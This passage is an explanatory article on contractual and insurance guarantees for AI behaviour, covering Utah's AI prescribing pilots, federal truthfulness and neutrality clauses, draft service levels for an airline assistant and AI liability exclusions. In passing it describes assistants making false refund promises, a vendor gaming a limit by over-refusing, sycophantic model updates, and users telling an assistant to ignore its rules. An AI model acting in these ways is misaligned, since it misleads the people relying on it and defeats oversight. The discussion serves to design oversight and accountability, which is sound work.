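Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If all of them were correct, that would support a limit of 0.03%. But the report doesn't give the number of errors, and test cases may be easier than real patients.

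The weekly sample is useful mainly for detecting a sudden decline. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and a faulty update made 5% of them wrong, they would have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks.

The airline handles 500 conversations in about 22 minutes, and a failure rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 false promises per million conversations, 600 times its limit. Utah can accept such a loose limit partly because a wrong acne cream usually does little harm. Fadul said his clinicians handle any treatment that isn't applied to the skin. Restricting what the AI can prescribe works much like the airline's permission gate, and probably protects patients more than the first 500 reviews do.

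The airline could still copy the stages. Approving the first 3,000 refund replies, at two minutes each, would take staff 100 hours. If they found no errors, the failure rate for those replies would be below 0.1%. The airline could then send the next 10,000 without approval and expect at most about 10 false promises, or $4,000 in claims at the earlier rate, before deciding whether to go further.

Utah tried this approach earlier in 2026 with riskier drugs. In Doctronic's pilot, an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in all 1,250 cases, that would put the error rate below about 0.24%. Eleven of the 14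 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials involved board members in planning the Nolla pilot.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts Nolla from certain rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. In return, the state has obtained a promise about process, which is that Nolla will follow its safety protocol. Nolla's terms of service also may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by its AI's output. There are no results yet to show how often the AI gets a prescription wrong.

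## What AI supply contracts promise today

Under the rules, suppliers and their customers set most of the figures themselves, so what a vendor owes for a model's behaviour depends largely on the contract. The big vendors' standard terms cover service availability and who pays for copyright claims, but seldom what the model may write. The US government has gone further since December 2025 by requiring its agencies to include truthfulness and political neutrality in their contracts for language models, though agencies can check both mainly by reading documents and collecting complaints.

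### What standard terms cover

Vendors' most precise promise is about uptime, such as Amazon's 99.9% for Bedrock. The closest they come to promising how a model will behave is their copyright protection. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers*, by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several others had offered paying customers protection against claims that AI output infringes someone's intellectual property. Each vendor's protection had exceptions. Anthropic's, for example, excluded certain claims arising from the customer's own prompts or from uses that broke the company's rules.

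This is an indemnity, so the vendor promises to pay but says nothing about how often its model copies protected work. It can probably afford this promise because copyright owners have to notice the copying and sue before anyone owes anything, and because the vendor can use the same legal arguments for all its customers. False statements about refunds are different because each passenger who believes one has a small, simple claim, and the vendor knows nothing about the airline's fare rules.

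Vendors therefore usually make the customer responsible for checking facts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts that also require customers to accept the latest version of Anthropic's commercial terms. Under the clause, the customer acknowledges that factual claims in the output "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". If the airline bought its assistant on these terms, it would in effect have agreed to keep doing the 33,000 hours of reading a month that the assistant was meant to replace.

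OpenAI's *Service Terms* give customers even less protection for beta and preview features, which are offered "as-is", with no warranty that they will be free of errors, and are excluded from any indemnity. The rules of conduct in OpenAI's services agreement bind the customer, who may not bypass the service's protective measures or safety mitigations, so an airline that plans to test its own assistant with 1,000 hostile prompts should probably get written permission first.

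Under terms like these, the airline could expect roughly the following:

| What happens | What the vendor would owe |
|---|---|
| The assistant is down for two hours in a month | On Bedrock, a credit of 10% of the month's charges in that region |
| The assistant copies a magazine article and the publisher sues | Protection against the claim, unless an exception applies |
| The assistant tells a passenger about a refund right that doesn't exist | Usually nothing |
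| An OpenAI beta feature causes any of these problems | Nothing |

### Where the 17% figure comes from

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for Stanford's legal technology centre, reports that only 17% of AI contracts contain a performance warranty, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary software services. The article uses data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts.

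The 17% figure covers only warranties that a product will work as its documentation describes. If the documentation warns that the assistant can make mistakes, a false statement about refunds does not breach the warranty. Such a warranty would help the airline only if the documentation contained a specific claim that could prove false, such as a failure rate. In a separate finding, the article reports that vendors commit to complying with all applicable laws in 17% of AI contracts, compared with 36% of software services contracts.

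TermScout gave Mack access to data from thousands of IT agreements, but Mack doesn't state how many were AI contracts or how TermScout chose them. If only 30 were AI contracts, a result of 17% would be consistent with a true share of about 6% to 35%. Even 35% is below 42%, so AI vendors probably give this warranty less often, unless the sample was badly unrepresentative.

The contracts in Mack's sample may also differ from those that determined buyers end up signing. TermScout's blog says that most software vendors leave this warranty out of their first draft, and that negotiation often produces broader protection. If the sample consisted mainly of first drafts, the 17% applies only to vendors' opening terms.

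In the same data, about 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, not far above the 81% for software services generally. Only 33% cover customers against other people's intellectual property claims, so the copyright protection that the biggest vendors advertise is far from standard among smaller ones.

### Truthfulness as a condition of sale

An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful" when users ask for facts and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily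 see them.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, told agencies how to turn these principles into contract terms in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum covers every language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, and expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Where practicable, agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend them.

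Read literally, "shall be truthful" is a hard guarantee that no vendor of a language model could keep. The memorandum's method of checking is much milder. An agency has to ask the vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often includes known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

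If an agency wants more, it can ask about the model's training, its standing instructions, and the results of any bias tests. It should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's parameters. The memorandum does not set a failure rate or require an agency to test the model itself.

The penalty for breach is also limited. Agencies should make the requirements "material", meaning important enough to affect eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct an identified problem. A vendor whose model gives a false answer can therefore keep the contract by correcting the problem, so in practice the government is buying a promise to respond to complaints.

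That is a reasonable requirement for a system that will sometimes fail, and a vendor can meet it. But it depends on users recognising false answers. An official who asks a model about a subject because she doesn't know it will find it hard to notice that the answer is wrong, just as the airline's passengers are unlikely to report a refund promise they believe.

### The Energy Department's clause

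The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers from May, shows what happens when lawyers turn the memorandum into a contract. The clause attached to it, "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles (APR 2026)", has six paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Main promises | How firm they are | What would show a breach |
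|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Principles | The system is "oriented toward" accurate output and doesn't "systematically" favour a viewpoint | An aim for accuracy, an absolute promise on systematic bias | Design records, or tests that reveal a consistent lean |
| (b) Accuracy | Reasonably designed processes, documented weaknesses, reasonable fixes for repeated errors | Mostly effort | Missing records, or no fix after notice |
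| (c) Neutrality | Default replies don't promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint; the contractor tests for bias and corrects it | Absolute for replies, effort for the tests | Read literally, one slanted reply |
| (d) Transparency | Four kinds of document, a way to report bad output, advance notice of important changes | Absolute | A missing document or a late notice |
| (e) Remedies | A plan to correct any material failure by a deadline | Absolute | No acceptable plan, or no action on it |
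| (f) Further transparency | Yearly re-verification, logging tools, and details of training and tests on request | Mostly absolute | A refused request or a missed yearly check |

Paragraph (a) is weaker than the principle behind it. The letter's definition requires models to be truthful, while the clause requires a system oriented toward accuracy "with documented limitations". A model that gets one answer in 100 wrong could meet that description. The contractor also acknowledges that the output is only advisory and won't be represented as a replacement for human judgment in decisions with legal or significant effects. These terms suit a tool for officials, who can check an answer before acting on it, but would suit the airline much less because its passengers use the assistant to find out what the rules are.

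The contractor's only express warranty, in paragraph (b), is that it developed the system in a reasonable way to promote factual output, using measures such as selected data sources, benchmarks and safeguards against invented content. Because the warranty covers processes, false answers don't breach it if those processes were sound, however many there are. When the government reports "repeated or systemic" errors, the contractor has to take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense, which may include "additional training or tuning". But the two sides have to agree on the timetable, and the clause doesn't specify what happens if they can't.

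The promise in paragraph (c) is much stronger. The contractor "will ensure" that default replies don't promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint, unless a user asks for a particular perspective. Preference fine-tuning can't support a promise this strong, just as it can't support a promise never to misstate refund rights.

The forbidden behaviour is also harder to define than a false refund promise. An accurate answer about the age of the Earth disadvantages the viewpoint that it is 6,000 years old, so a contractor could breach paragraph (c) by complying with paragraph (b). An airline and its vendor can settle a dispute over a reply by checking the fare rules, but no such document exists for neutrality.

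Testers can at least look for a consistent lean, using what the clause calls "prompt-pair" tests. They might ask a model to list the main criticisms of one party's energy policy, then of the other's, and have graders compare the tone. Suppose graders see a difference in 60 pairs, and the model is kinder to the same party in 40 of them. A neutral model would produce a split at least that uneven only a little over 1% of the time, so this is good evidence of a lean, provided the graders are neutral too. But the clause doesn't specify how large a lean must be to count as systematic, so the parties could accept all these figures and still dispute whether the contractor is in breach.

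The promises in paragraphs (d) and (f) are the easiest for a contractor to keep and for an official to check. They also require a contractor that supplies a modified version of another company's model to disclose any fine-tuning on request and explain how it should affect the model's behaviour. This can tell a buyer a lot, since a reseller's extra training may undo some of the original developer's work. But disclosure doesn't guarantee how the model will behave, and an honest contractor might have to say that it doesn't know what effect the fine-tuning will have.

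Under paragraph (e), the government acts only if it "reasonably determines" that the contractor has materially failed to comply. It then sends a notice and sets a deadline for a corrective plan. If the contractor misses the deadline, the government can withhold payment, suspend functions of the system, record the failure for officials who award later contracts, or pursue termination. One slanted reply is unlikely to lead to any of this, even if it breaches paragraph (c).

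Contractors still have a reason to take the absolute wording seriously. Under the federal False Claims Act, a company that knowingly claims payment while concealing a breach of a material requirement can owe three times the government's loss. Calling a requirement material in the contract doesn't settle whether it is, but it helps the government's case. A contractor whose own tests show a lean would be unwise to keep invoicing without disclosing it.

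The clause contains no accuracy figure, but the letter tells contracting officers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in the description of each purchase, so an individual contract could add one. The letter doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

### From "ensure" to "reasonable efforts"

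The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, took longer to write its clause and ended up with a weaker promise. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June draft, which required contractors to ensure that a model was "developed and monitored" according to the two principles. An earlier draft had made contractors liable for the cost of removing a model if the agency ended the contract over a breach. The June draft added written notice, an explanation of the government's reasons and a chance to fix the problem first.

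The industry still objected. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to limit the duty to "commercially reasonable efforts" and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), published in the trade publication FedScoop, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major concerns about the draft.

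The final text largely gives the industry what it wanted on this point. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to give factual answers and prioritise accuracy. The same sentence adds that the model "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete, and a strict official could read this as an absolute duty.

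GSA kept strong powers in return. Without having to prove a breach, it may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. A buyer that can stop using a model immediately has less need of a promise that the model will never fail, although suspension doesn't compensate for harm that has already happened. If GSA ends a contract because of a contractor's breach, the contractor's liability for removing the system is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

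The contractor also has seven calendar days to report material changes that make the output materially more biased or less truthful, or that weaken its safeguards. That is slow for the airline, whose assistant handles about 233,000 conversations in seven days. An update that caused a false refund statement in 1% of them would produce about 2,300 false statements before the notice was due. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o after three days, so a notice on the seventh day could have arrived after the withdrawal had begun. The Energy Department's clause is more useful because it requires notice before the change.

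Advance notice is most valuable to a buyer that can test the new version. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that GSA's clause combines three things: notice of a change, access to the new version, and testing by the buyer. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure when they renew a contract, but not assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations, so it could take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it from the end of September 2026, and it became mandatory on 19 October for new contracts it covers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November. By early December the clause had been mandatory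 for less than seven weeks, which is too short to judge how strictly officials will enforce it.

Lawyers and campaigners have identified where disputes could arise. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was, "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but doesn't know what the clause means by "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may also test for. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which welcomed the changes, warns that an agency could still use the vague wording to put political pressure on a vendor. A vague specification can therefore hurt the vendor as well as the buyer, because an official who can suspend the contract may decide what the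 specification means.

### The vendors' case and the buyers' reply

A contract can promise how often a model will behave as specified, so the vendors' usual objection that AI is probabilistic doesn't rule out a guarantee. Mack suggests that buyers ask for warranties tied to specific performance measures, with retraining or credits as the remedy.

The vendors' argument about control is better. Many businesses sell AI that they didn't build. Vought accepts that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information it gets and the changes it can request depend on whether the original developer cooperates. A reseller that promised neutral or accurate output would be guaranteeing a model that it can't retrain and that the developer might replace next month. The customer also controls part of the result through its instructions, documents and any further tuning.

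Buyers can reply that they control even less. The airline can keep its refund policy up to date, but it can't inspect the comparisons the vendor used for tuning, and it may learn about a model update only after passengers do. If neither the developer nor the reseller accepts any risk, the airline bears all of it, even for errors that only the developer could have prevented. This supports dividing liability according to who controlled the cause, rather than making the vendor pay for everything.

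The vendors' other good argument is about price. Suppose the vendor charges 10 cents per conversation, or $100,000 a month. The faulty update described earlier, which costs the airline $4 million in a month, would equal 40 months of fees. A vendor that accepted unlimited liability for such losses would have to charge much more, and careful customers would be paying for careless ones. This justifies capping the vendor's liability, but not refusing to state the assistant's failure rate, which the vendor can measure at a known cost.

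### When a disclaimer doesn't work

A vendor can't always rely on its disclaimer. In the United States, the main rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods. If a court can't reconcile a specific warranty in a contract with a general disclaimer, it enforces the warranty. A vendor that writes "at most 10 false refund statements per 1,000,000 conversations" into the contract can't cancel that promise by also stating that output is provided "as is". A salesperson's spoken promise is much weaker, because the written contract often states that it is the whole agreement.

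The code also implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller can exclude it, but a written exclusion normally has to be conspicuous and mention "merchantability", unless it uses a phrase like "as is". If the contract limits the buyer to one remedy, such as repair, and the seller repeatedly fails to provide it, the buyer may be able to seek other remedies. Courts disagree about how far these rules apply to software that customers rent, so the airline shouldn't rely on them.

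Other countries restrict disclaimers between businesses more directly. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in its standard terms must be reasonable. These controls don't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it. In Germany, a company can't exclude liability in advance for harm it causes intentionally, and courts can strike out unfair standard terms even when both sides are businesses. A buyer's location can also determine which company it contracts with. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with its Irish company, and all others with its American one.

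The airline has less freedom to disclaim liability than its vendor does. Consumer law in the EU and the UK lets courts disregard unfair terms, and a passenger could argue that it is unfair for an airline to offer advice about its own refund rules while refusing all responsibility for that advice. The airline could therefore owe passengers money for the assistant's mistakes while a valid disclaimer stops it from recovering anything from the vendor.

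The US government avoids much of this through GSA's clause, which overrides any conflicting terms of service, including ones that an employee accepts by clicking a button. But a vendor's warning that its model may be wrong doesn't obviously conflict with a duty to use reasonable efforts, so the vendor may be able to keep the warning.

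## Writing and insuring a service level for conduct

Standard terms leave the airline to pay for false refund statements. If it wants the vendor to share that cost, the two sides have to write a service level of their own. A first draft might look like this:

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Forbidden behaviour | "A failure is a reply that tells a passenger they have a refund right that the airline's refund policy, applied to their booking, does not give them." |
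| Grader | "An outside reviewer, whom both parties choose and pay equally, decides whether a reply is a failure." |
| Sample | "Each month the reviewer reads 20,000 random conversations." |
| Limit | "The assistant will make at most 10 failures per 1,000,000 conversations in each calendar month." |
| Version | "The limit applies to the model, instructions, filters and refund policy listed in Schedule A." |
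| Hostile users | "Conversations in which a passenger tries to manipulate the assistant do not count." |
| Remedy | "If the assistant exceeds the limit, the vendor credits 25% of the month's fees." |

This would work badly because the limit would penalise a good vendor about one month in eleven, the sample would rarely contain a failure, and the vendor could end its promise by updating the model.

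### Deciding what counts as a failure

Researchers have begun to write such terms as "behaviour contracts". Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives a contract five parts:

- **C, context:** who is asking, and what evidence the assistant must have, such as the booking record
- **I, input:** the kind of request the contract covers
- **A, acceptable outcomes:** a set of good results, which can include passing the case to staff
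- **V, verdict:** a procedure that grades each conversation as a pass, a fail or indeterminate
- **G, operating limits:** caps on time, cost and tool use, plus absolute prohibitions

The third verdict, indeterminate, covers a case the airline's draft omits. Reviewers may be unable to agree whether "You should be able to get your money back" promises a refund. Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure if the rule concerns safety or when to withhold an answer, and excludes it from the count if the rule concerns quality. The choice matters because the limit is so low that ten indeterminate replies per million would use up the vendor's whole allowance if counted as failures.

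Song also distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. If the booking system times out, the assistant must say so or pass the case on, and may not treat the booking as nonexistent. Song sets a separate limit on refusals when the assistant had the evidence it needed, because a vendor could otherwise meet any limit on false statements by sending every refund question to staff. The airline's clause needs a second limit for this, such as a maximum share of refund conversations that go to staff.

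This is a good checklist for a drafter, but Song has barely tested it. One of the two case studies runs three cases through a program that allocates electrical power and involves no language model. The other uses invented figures, as Song acknowledges.

### The same three letters with two meanings

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adds a probability. The framework divides rules into hard ones, which an agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break if it recovers soon enough. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" a contract over a session of T steps if, given a proper start, both of these hold:

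P(every hard rule holds at every step from 0 to T) ≥ p

P(whenever the share of soft rules kept falls below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p

For the airline, "never state a refund right that doesn't exist" would be a hard rule and "stay polite" a soft one. If each conversation is one session, a limit of 10 failures per million conversations means p = 0.99999. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses, which would allow up to 10,000 failures per million.

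Soft rules are much easier to keep if the agent can repair its breaches. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its steps has only about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step session without a breach. If it repairs 95% of its breaches in time, the chance that it leaves no breach unrepaired is at least 95%, although it still breaks the rule about once per session. That is acceptable for rules about tone, but a passenger who reads a false refund promise may buy a ticket before the correction arrives, so the airline should keep refunds among the hard rules.

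Bhardwaj tested the framework in 1,980 sessions with seven models, which followed between 88% and 100% of the hard rules. Even 1,980 sessions without a breach would support a limit no lower than about 1,500 failures per million sessions. The software also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft breaches per session that agents without a contract missed. In the follow-up paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against reading too much into that comparison because the agents without a contract had no way to report a soft breach.

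*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same notation differently, with k as the number of consecutive observations and δ as the limit on a score for how far behaviour has drifted. Suppose a vendor promises "(0.99999, 0.1, 3)-satisfaction". Under Bhardwaj's definition, the 3 means that the agent has three steps to recover from a soft breach, whereas under *AgentAssay*'s, three good conversations in a row would meet the required rate. The parties should therefore write the promise out in words.

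Jouneaux and Cabot propose AgentSLA, a language for writing service levels that software could read. Each guarantee specifies the agent, a target for some metric, and the conditions under which the guarantee applies. The metric can be an average over a set window, include a stated uncertainty, or measure the change from one window to the next. Both parties' monitoring tools could then use the same file.

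So far the accompanying software only checks that such a file is well formed. Users can't add their own metrics, so the airline would have to count false refund statements under a general metric such as accuracy. Jouneaux and Cabot have discussed their list of qualities with partners in a research project but haven't formally tested it, and they note that an agent receiving such a file today would ignore it.

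### Breaching the limit by bad luck

Suppose the assistant, with its tuning and filters, averages 6.9 failures per million conversations. The number in any one month varies around that average and roughly follows a Poisson distribution:

P(X = x) = e^(−6.9) · 6.9^x / x!

The probability of 11 or more failures is about 9%, so the vendor would breach the draft limit in about one month in eleven even though its assistant is better than promised. Over a year, it would have a 68% chance of at least one breach.

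A longer averaging period helps both sides, provided they can count every failure:

| Period | Failures allowed | Chance of breach if the assistant averages 6.9 per million | Chance of breach if it averages 13.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 9% | 81% |
| 3 months | 30 | 2% | 96% |
| 12 months | 120 | 0.005% | Over 99.9% |

A yearly limit can be slow to catch a rise in failures. After eleven ordinary months, a vendor would have had about 76 failures and could have another 44 in the twelfth without a breach. A quarterly limit with a monthly alarm seems a sensible compromise. If the alarm goes off at more than 20 failures in a month, chance alone would trigger it less than once in 80,000 months.

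A vendor may want to show that its assistant is good enough before the quarter ends. An ordinary test doesn't allow early stopping, but Bhardwaj and colleagues describe one that does. It tracks an imaginary bettor who starts with $1 and bets before each conversation that it will contain no failure, at odds that would be fair if the true failure rate were exactly 10 per million. If the rate is 10 per million or higher, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The vendor can therefore check the balance at any time and claim a rate below 10 per million once the balance reaches $20.

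With the best stakes for an assistant that averages 6.9, each good conversation multiplies the balance by 1.0000031 and each failure multiplies it by 0.69. The balance would take about 5.6 million checked conversations on average to reach $20. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried the test on simulations of an agent that succeeded exactly 80% of the time. It wrongly found a success rate above 80% in at most 4.7% of runs.

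### What 20,000 transcripts reveal

In the draft, the reviewer reads only 20,000 conversations a month. At 6.9 failures per million, that sample contains 0.138 failures on average, so the reviewer has about a 13% chance of finding any.

One failure in an audit of 20,000 is equivalent to 50 per million, five times the limit. The audit can't produce any estimate between zero and 50, so a good vendor would appear to be far over the limit about one month in eight. An assistant with a failure rate ten times the limit would have a 14% chance of an audit that finds no failures.

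The reviewer could find far more failures with the same amount of reading by sampling only conversations about refunds. If the airline has 50,000 of these a month and all the failures occur in them, a sample of 20,000 contains 40% of the failures, or about 2.8. The chance of finding at least one rises to 94%. Over a quarter, the limit of 30 failures becomes 12 in the sample. An assistant that averages 6.9 failures per million would exceed this limit by chance in about 8% of quarters, and one that averages 20 would exceed it in more than 99%.

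Each side also has a financial reason to miscount failures. A vendor that grades its own assistant saves money on every failure it overlooks, and a grader that misses half the failures makes a rate of 20 per million look like 10. The airline benefits from overcounting. If the vendor charges $100,000 a month, the eleventh failure would cost it $25,000, so both sides would fight hard over one ambiguous sentence.

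The parties can reduce these incentives in several ways:

- The vendor pays a fixed sum for each failure above the limit, so that no single reply decides everything.
- The airline's software draws the sample, and the vendor doesn't see it beforehand.
- The airline plants false promises in the sample to check the reviewer.
- The vendor pays half as much for a failure that it reports before the reviewer finds it.

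Under Song's rule, software that automatically improves an agent may not change the criteria that decide its own score. The same rule should apply to the vendor.

### New versions and hostile passengers

Under the draft, the limit covers only the versions listed in Schedule A. Replacing the model would therefore release the vendor from its promise just when the risk of new errors is highest. But the vendor has a fair reason to want such a list, since a measured failure rate applies only to the configuration tested.

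Song's answer is a release manifest, a list of the exact versions of everything the developer deploys together. If a supplier retires a model, its replacement requires a new list and a new round of tests. The airline could adopt this by adding one sentence: "The vendor may not replace any item in Schedule A until the new version has passed the agreed test, and the limit then applies to the new version." The airline would also have to follow the list itself, since a change to its own refund policy could cause failures too.

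The exclusion for hostile users needs more care, because almost any failure looks provoked to someone who already knows how the conversation ended. The reviewer should first read the passenger's messages without the assistant's replies and decide whether the passenger was trying to manipulate the assistant. Telling the assistant to ignore its rules or posing as airline staff would count as manipulation. Insisting, complaining or being wrong about the fare rules would not, because ordinary passengers do all three.

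Excluded conversations should be subtracted from both the failure count and the total. The test before each release should still include hostile prompts. The contract should also require the vendor to explain any sharp rise in the number of exclusions.

### When paying is cheaper than counting

Checking 20,000 refund conversations at two minutes each takes about 667 hours a month, or $26,700 at $40 an hour. The failures may cost much less. If each one cost C$812, as in *Moffatt*, an average of 6.9 a month would cost about C$5,600.

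A vendor could agree to pay that. Doing so would add about half a Canadian cent to the price of each conversation, and in 199 months out of 200 the bill would be no more than C$11,400. The vendor wouldn't have to promise zero failures. The parties wouldn't need a monthly audit, because the airline learns of each claim when a passenger makes it, but they would still need logs to check it.

The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody learns the failure rate. Some passengers will believe a false promise, lose money and never file a claim. An airline that cares about those passengers, or has to answer to a regulator, still needs some way to measure that rate.

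Many vendors already tie their fees to results, though not to truthfulness. Intercom launched its customer-service AI, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation, and Zendesk and Sierra have offered similar pricing for theirs since 2024. Under this pricing, a buyer doesn't pay for an assistant that resolves nothing, but a false refund promise can still count as a resolution and earn the fee. An airline buying on these terms should at least demand the fee back when this happens, and preferably the cost of the resulting claim too.

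### Ten thousand failures at once

Failures that share a cause can produce many claims at once. If the faulty update described earlier, which affects 1% of a month's conversations, led to 10,000 claims of C$812 each, they would cost C$8.1 million, about as much as 120 years of ordinary failures.

Even a small chance of such an event would make up most of the price of the promise. If the vendor put the chance at 1% a month, it would have to add C$81,000 a month to the C$5,600. At 0.1%, it would add about C$8,100. Nobody has the data to say which estimate is closer. A single large loss, such as an injury to a passenger who followed wrong advice about allergens, is similarly hard to price.

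Acting quickly can reduce the loss more than any credit can. If the airline reads 300 random conversations every day, as described earlier, it will probably notice a 1% failure rate on the first day. Switching the assistant off after one day would limit the damage to about 333 failures, or C$271,000. The remedy should therefore include the right to suspend the assistant or return to the previous version.

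Insurers normally cover large, rare losses by pooling them, but this works poorly when the customers all depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing C$8.1 million. The expected total is C$81 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will stay below about C$150 million in 99 years out of 100. If one faulty model causes all of them, the insurer will typically pay nothing in 99 years out of every 100 and C$8.1 billion in the other.

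Insurers are aware of this. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) describes a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, turning one faulty unit into thousands of identical claims. Lyons considers this a problem for anyone setting a price, since insurers have little loss history to work from.

### What ordinary policies now exclude

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover AI losses that insurers hadn't priced. Lyons compares this "silent AI" to hacking losses 20 years ago, which insurers eventually excluded from ordinary policies and covered separately.

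Most American general liability insurers build on standard forms from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* says insurers had asked for tools to deal with the risk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out the three forms:

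| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

A lawyer who spoke to Jergler has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these forms, and expects insurers to adopt the exclusions soon.

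The new forms make little difference to the airline's usual failure. A passenger who loses only the price of a ticket has suffered none of these kinds of harm, so general liability insurance normally wouldn't have paid anyway. The exclusions matter if the assistant wrongly tells a passenger with a nut allergy that a meal is safe. They also matter if it falsely accuses a travel agent of fraud, because personal and advertising injury includes defamation.

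These exclusions may also apply more broadly than a buyer expects. According to Lyons, CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses. An assistant that only picks from 200 approved replies could still fall under that definition if it runs on a language model, even though people wrote every word that passengers see.

Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions, usually covers financial losses from bad advice. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading in these policies too. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company collects evidence to help insurers price AI risk, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that most companies haven't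 bought AI-specific cover.

But RAND, a policy research organisation, read regulatory filings and found that most insurers neither cover nor exclude AI losses explicitly, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). That silence may favour the customer, but the airline would find out only after making a claim. Even an insurer that discusses the risk may leave coverage unclear. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AXA XL lists defective output that harms a third party among four AI loss scenarios, and says each engages different policies without specifying which.

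### Cover for AI failure

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover called aiSure since 2018. Under this cover, a vendor guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor for what it owes them if the model falls short. Armilla began selling a liability policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), founded around the same time, combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. A newer company, Harbor, has raised $10 million to monitor a customer's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

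Armilla's policy, as launched, triggered payment if a model performed worse than it had in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. That trigger would be useless to the airline, because even the faulty update that caused 10,000 false promises would lower the share of conversations without one only from 99.999% to 99%. The airline needs a trigger based on the number of false refund statements, as defined in its contract with the vendor.

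The policy's limit may also be too low for large losses. A limit of C$1 million would cover about 1,230 of the 10,000 claims. Ordinary failures don't need insurance. The vendor could pay the first C$20,000 of losses each month itself, which would cover 24 failures, and insure only the losses above that. Paying for ordinary failures would preserve its incentive to prevent them.

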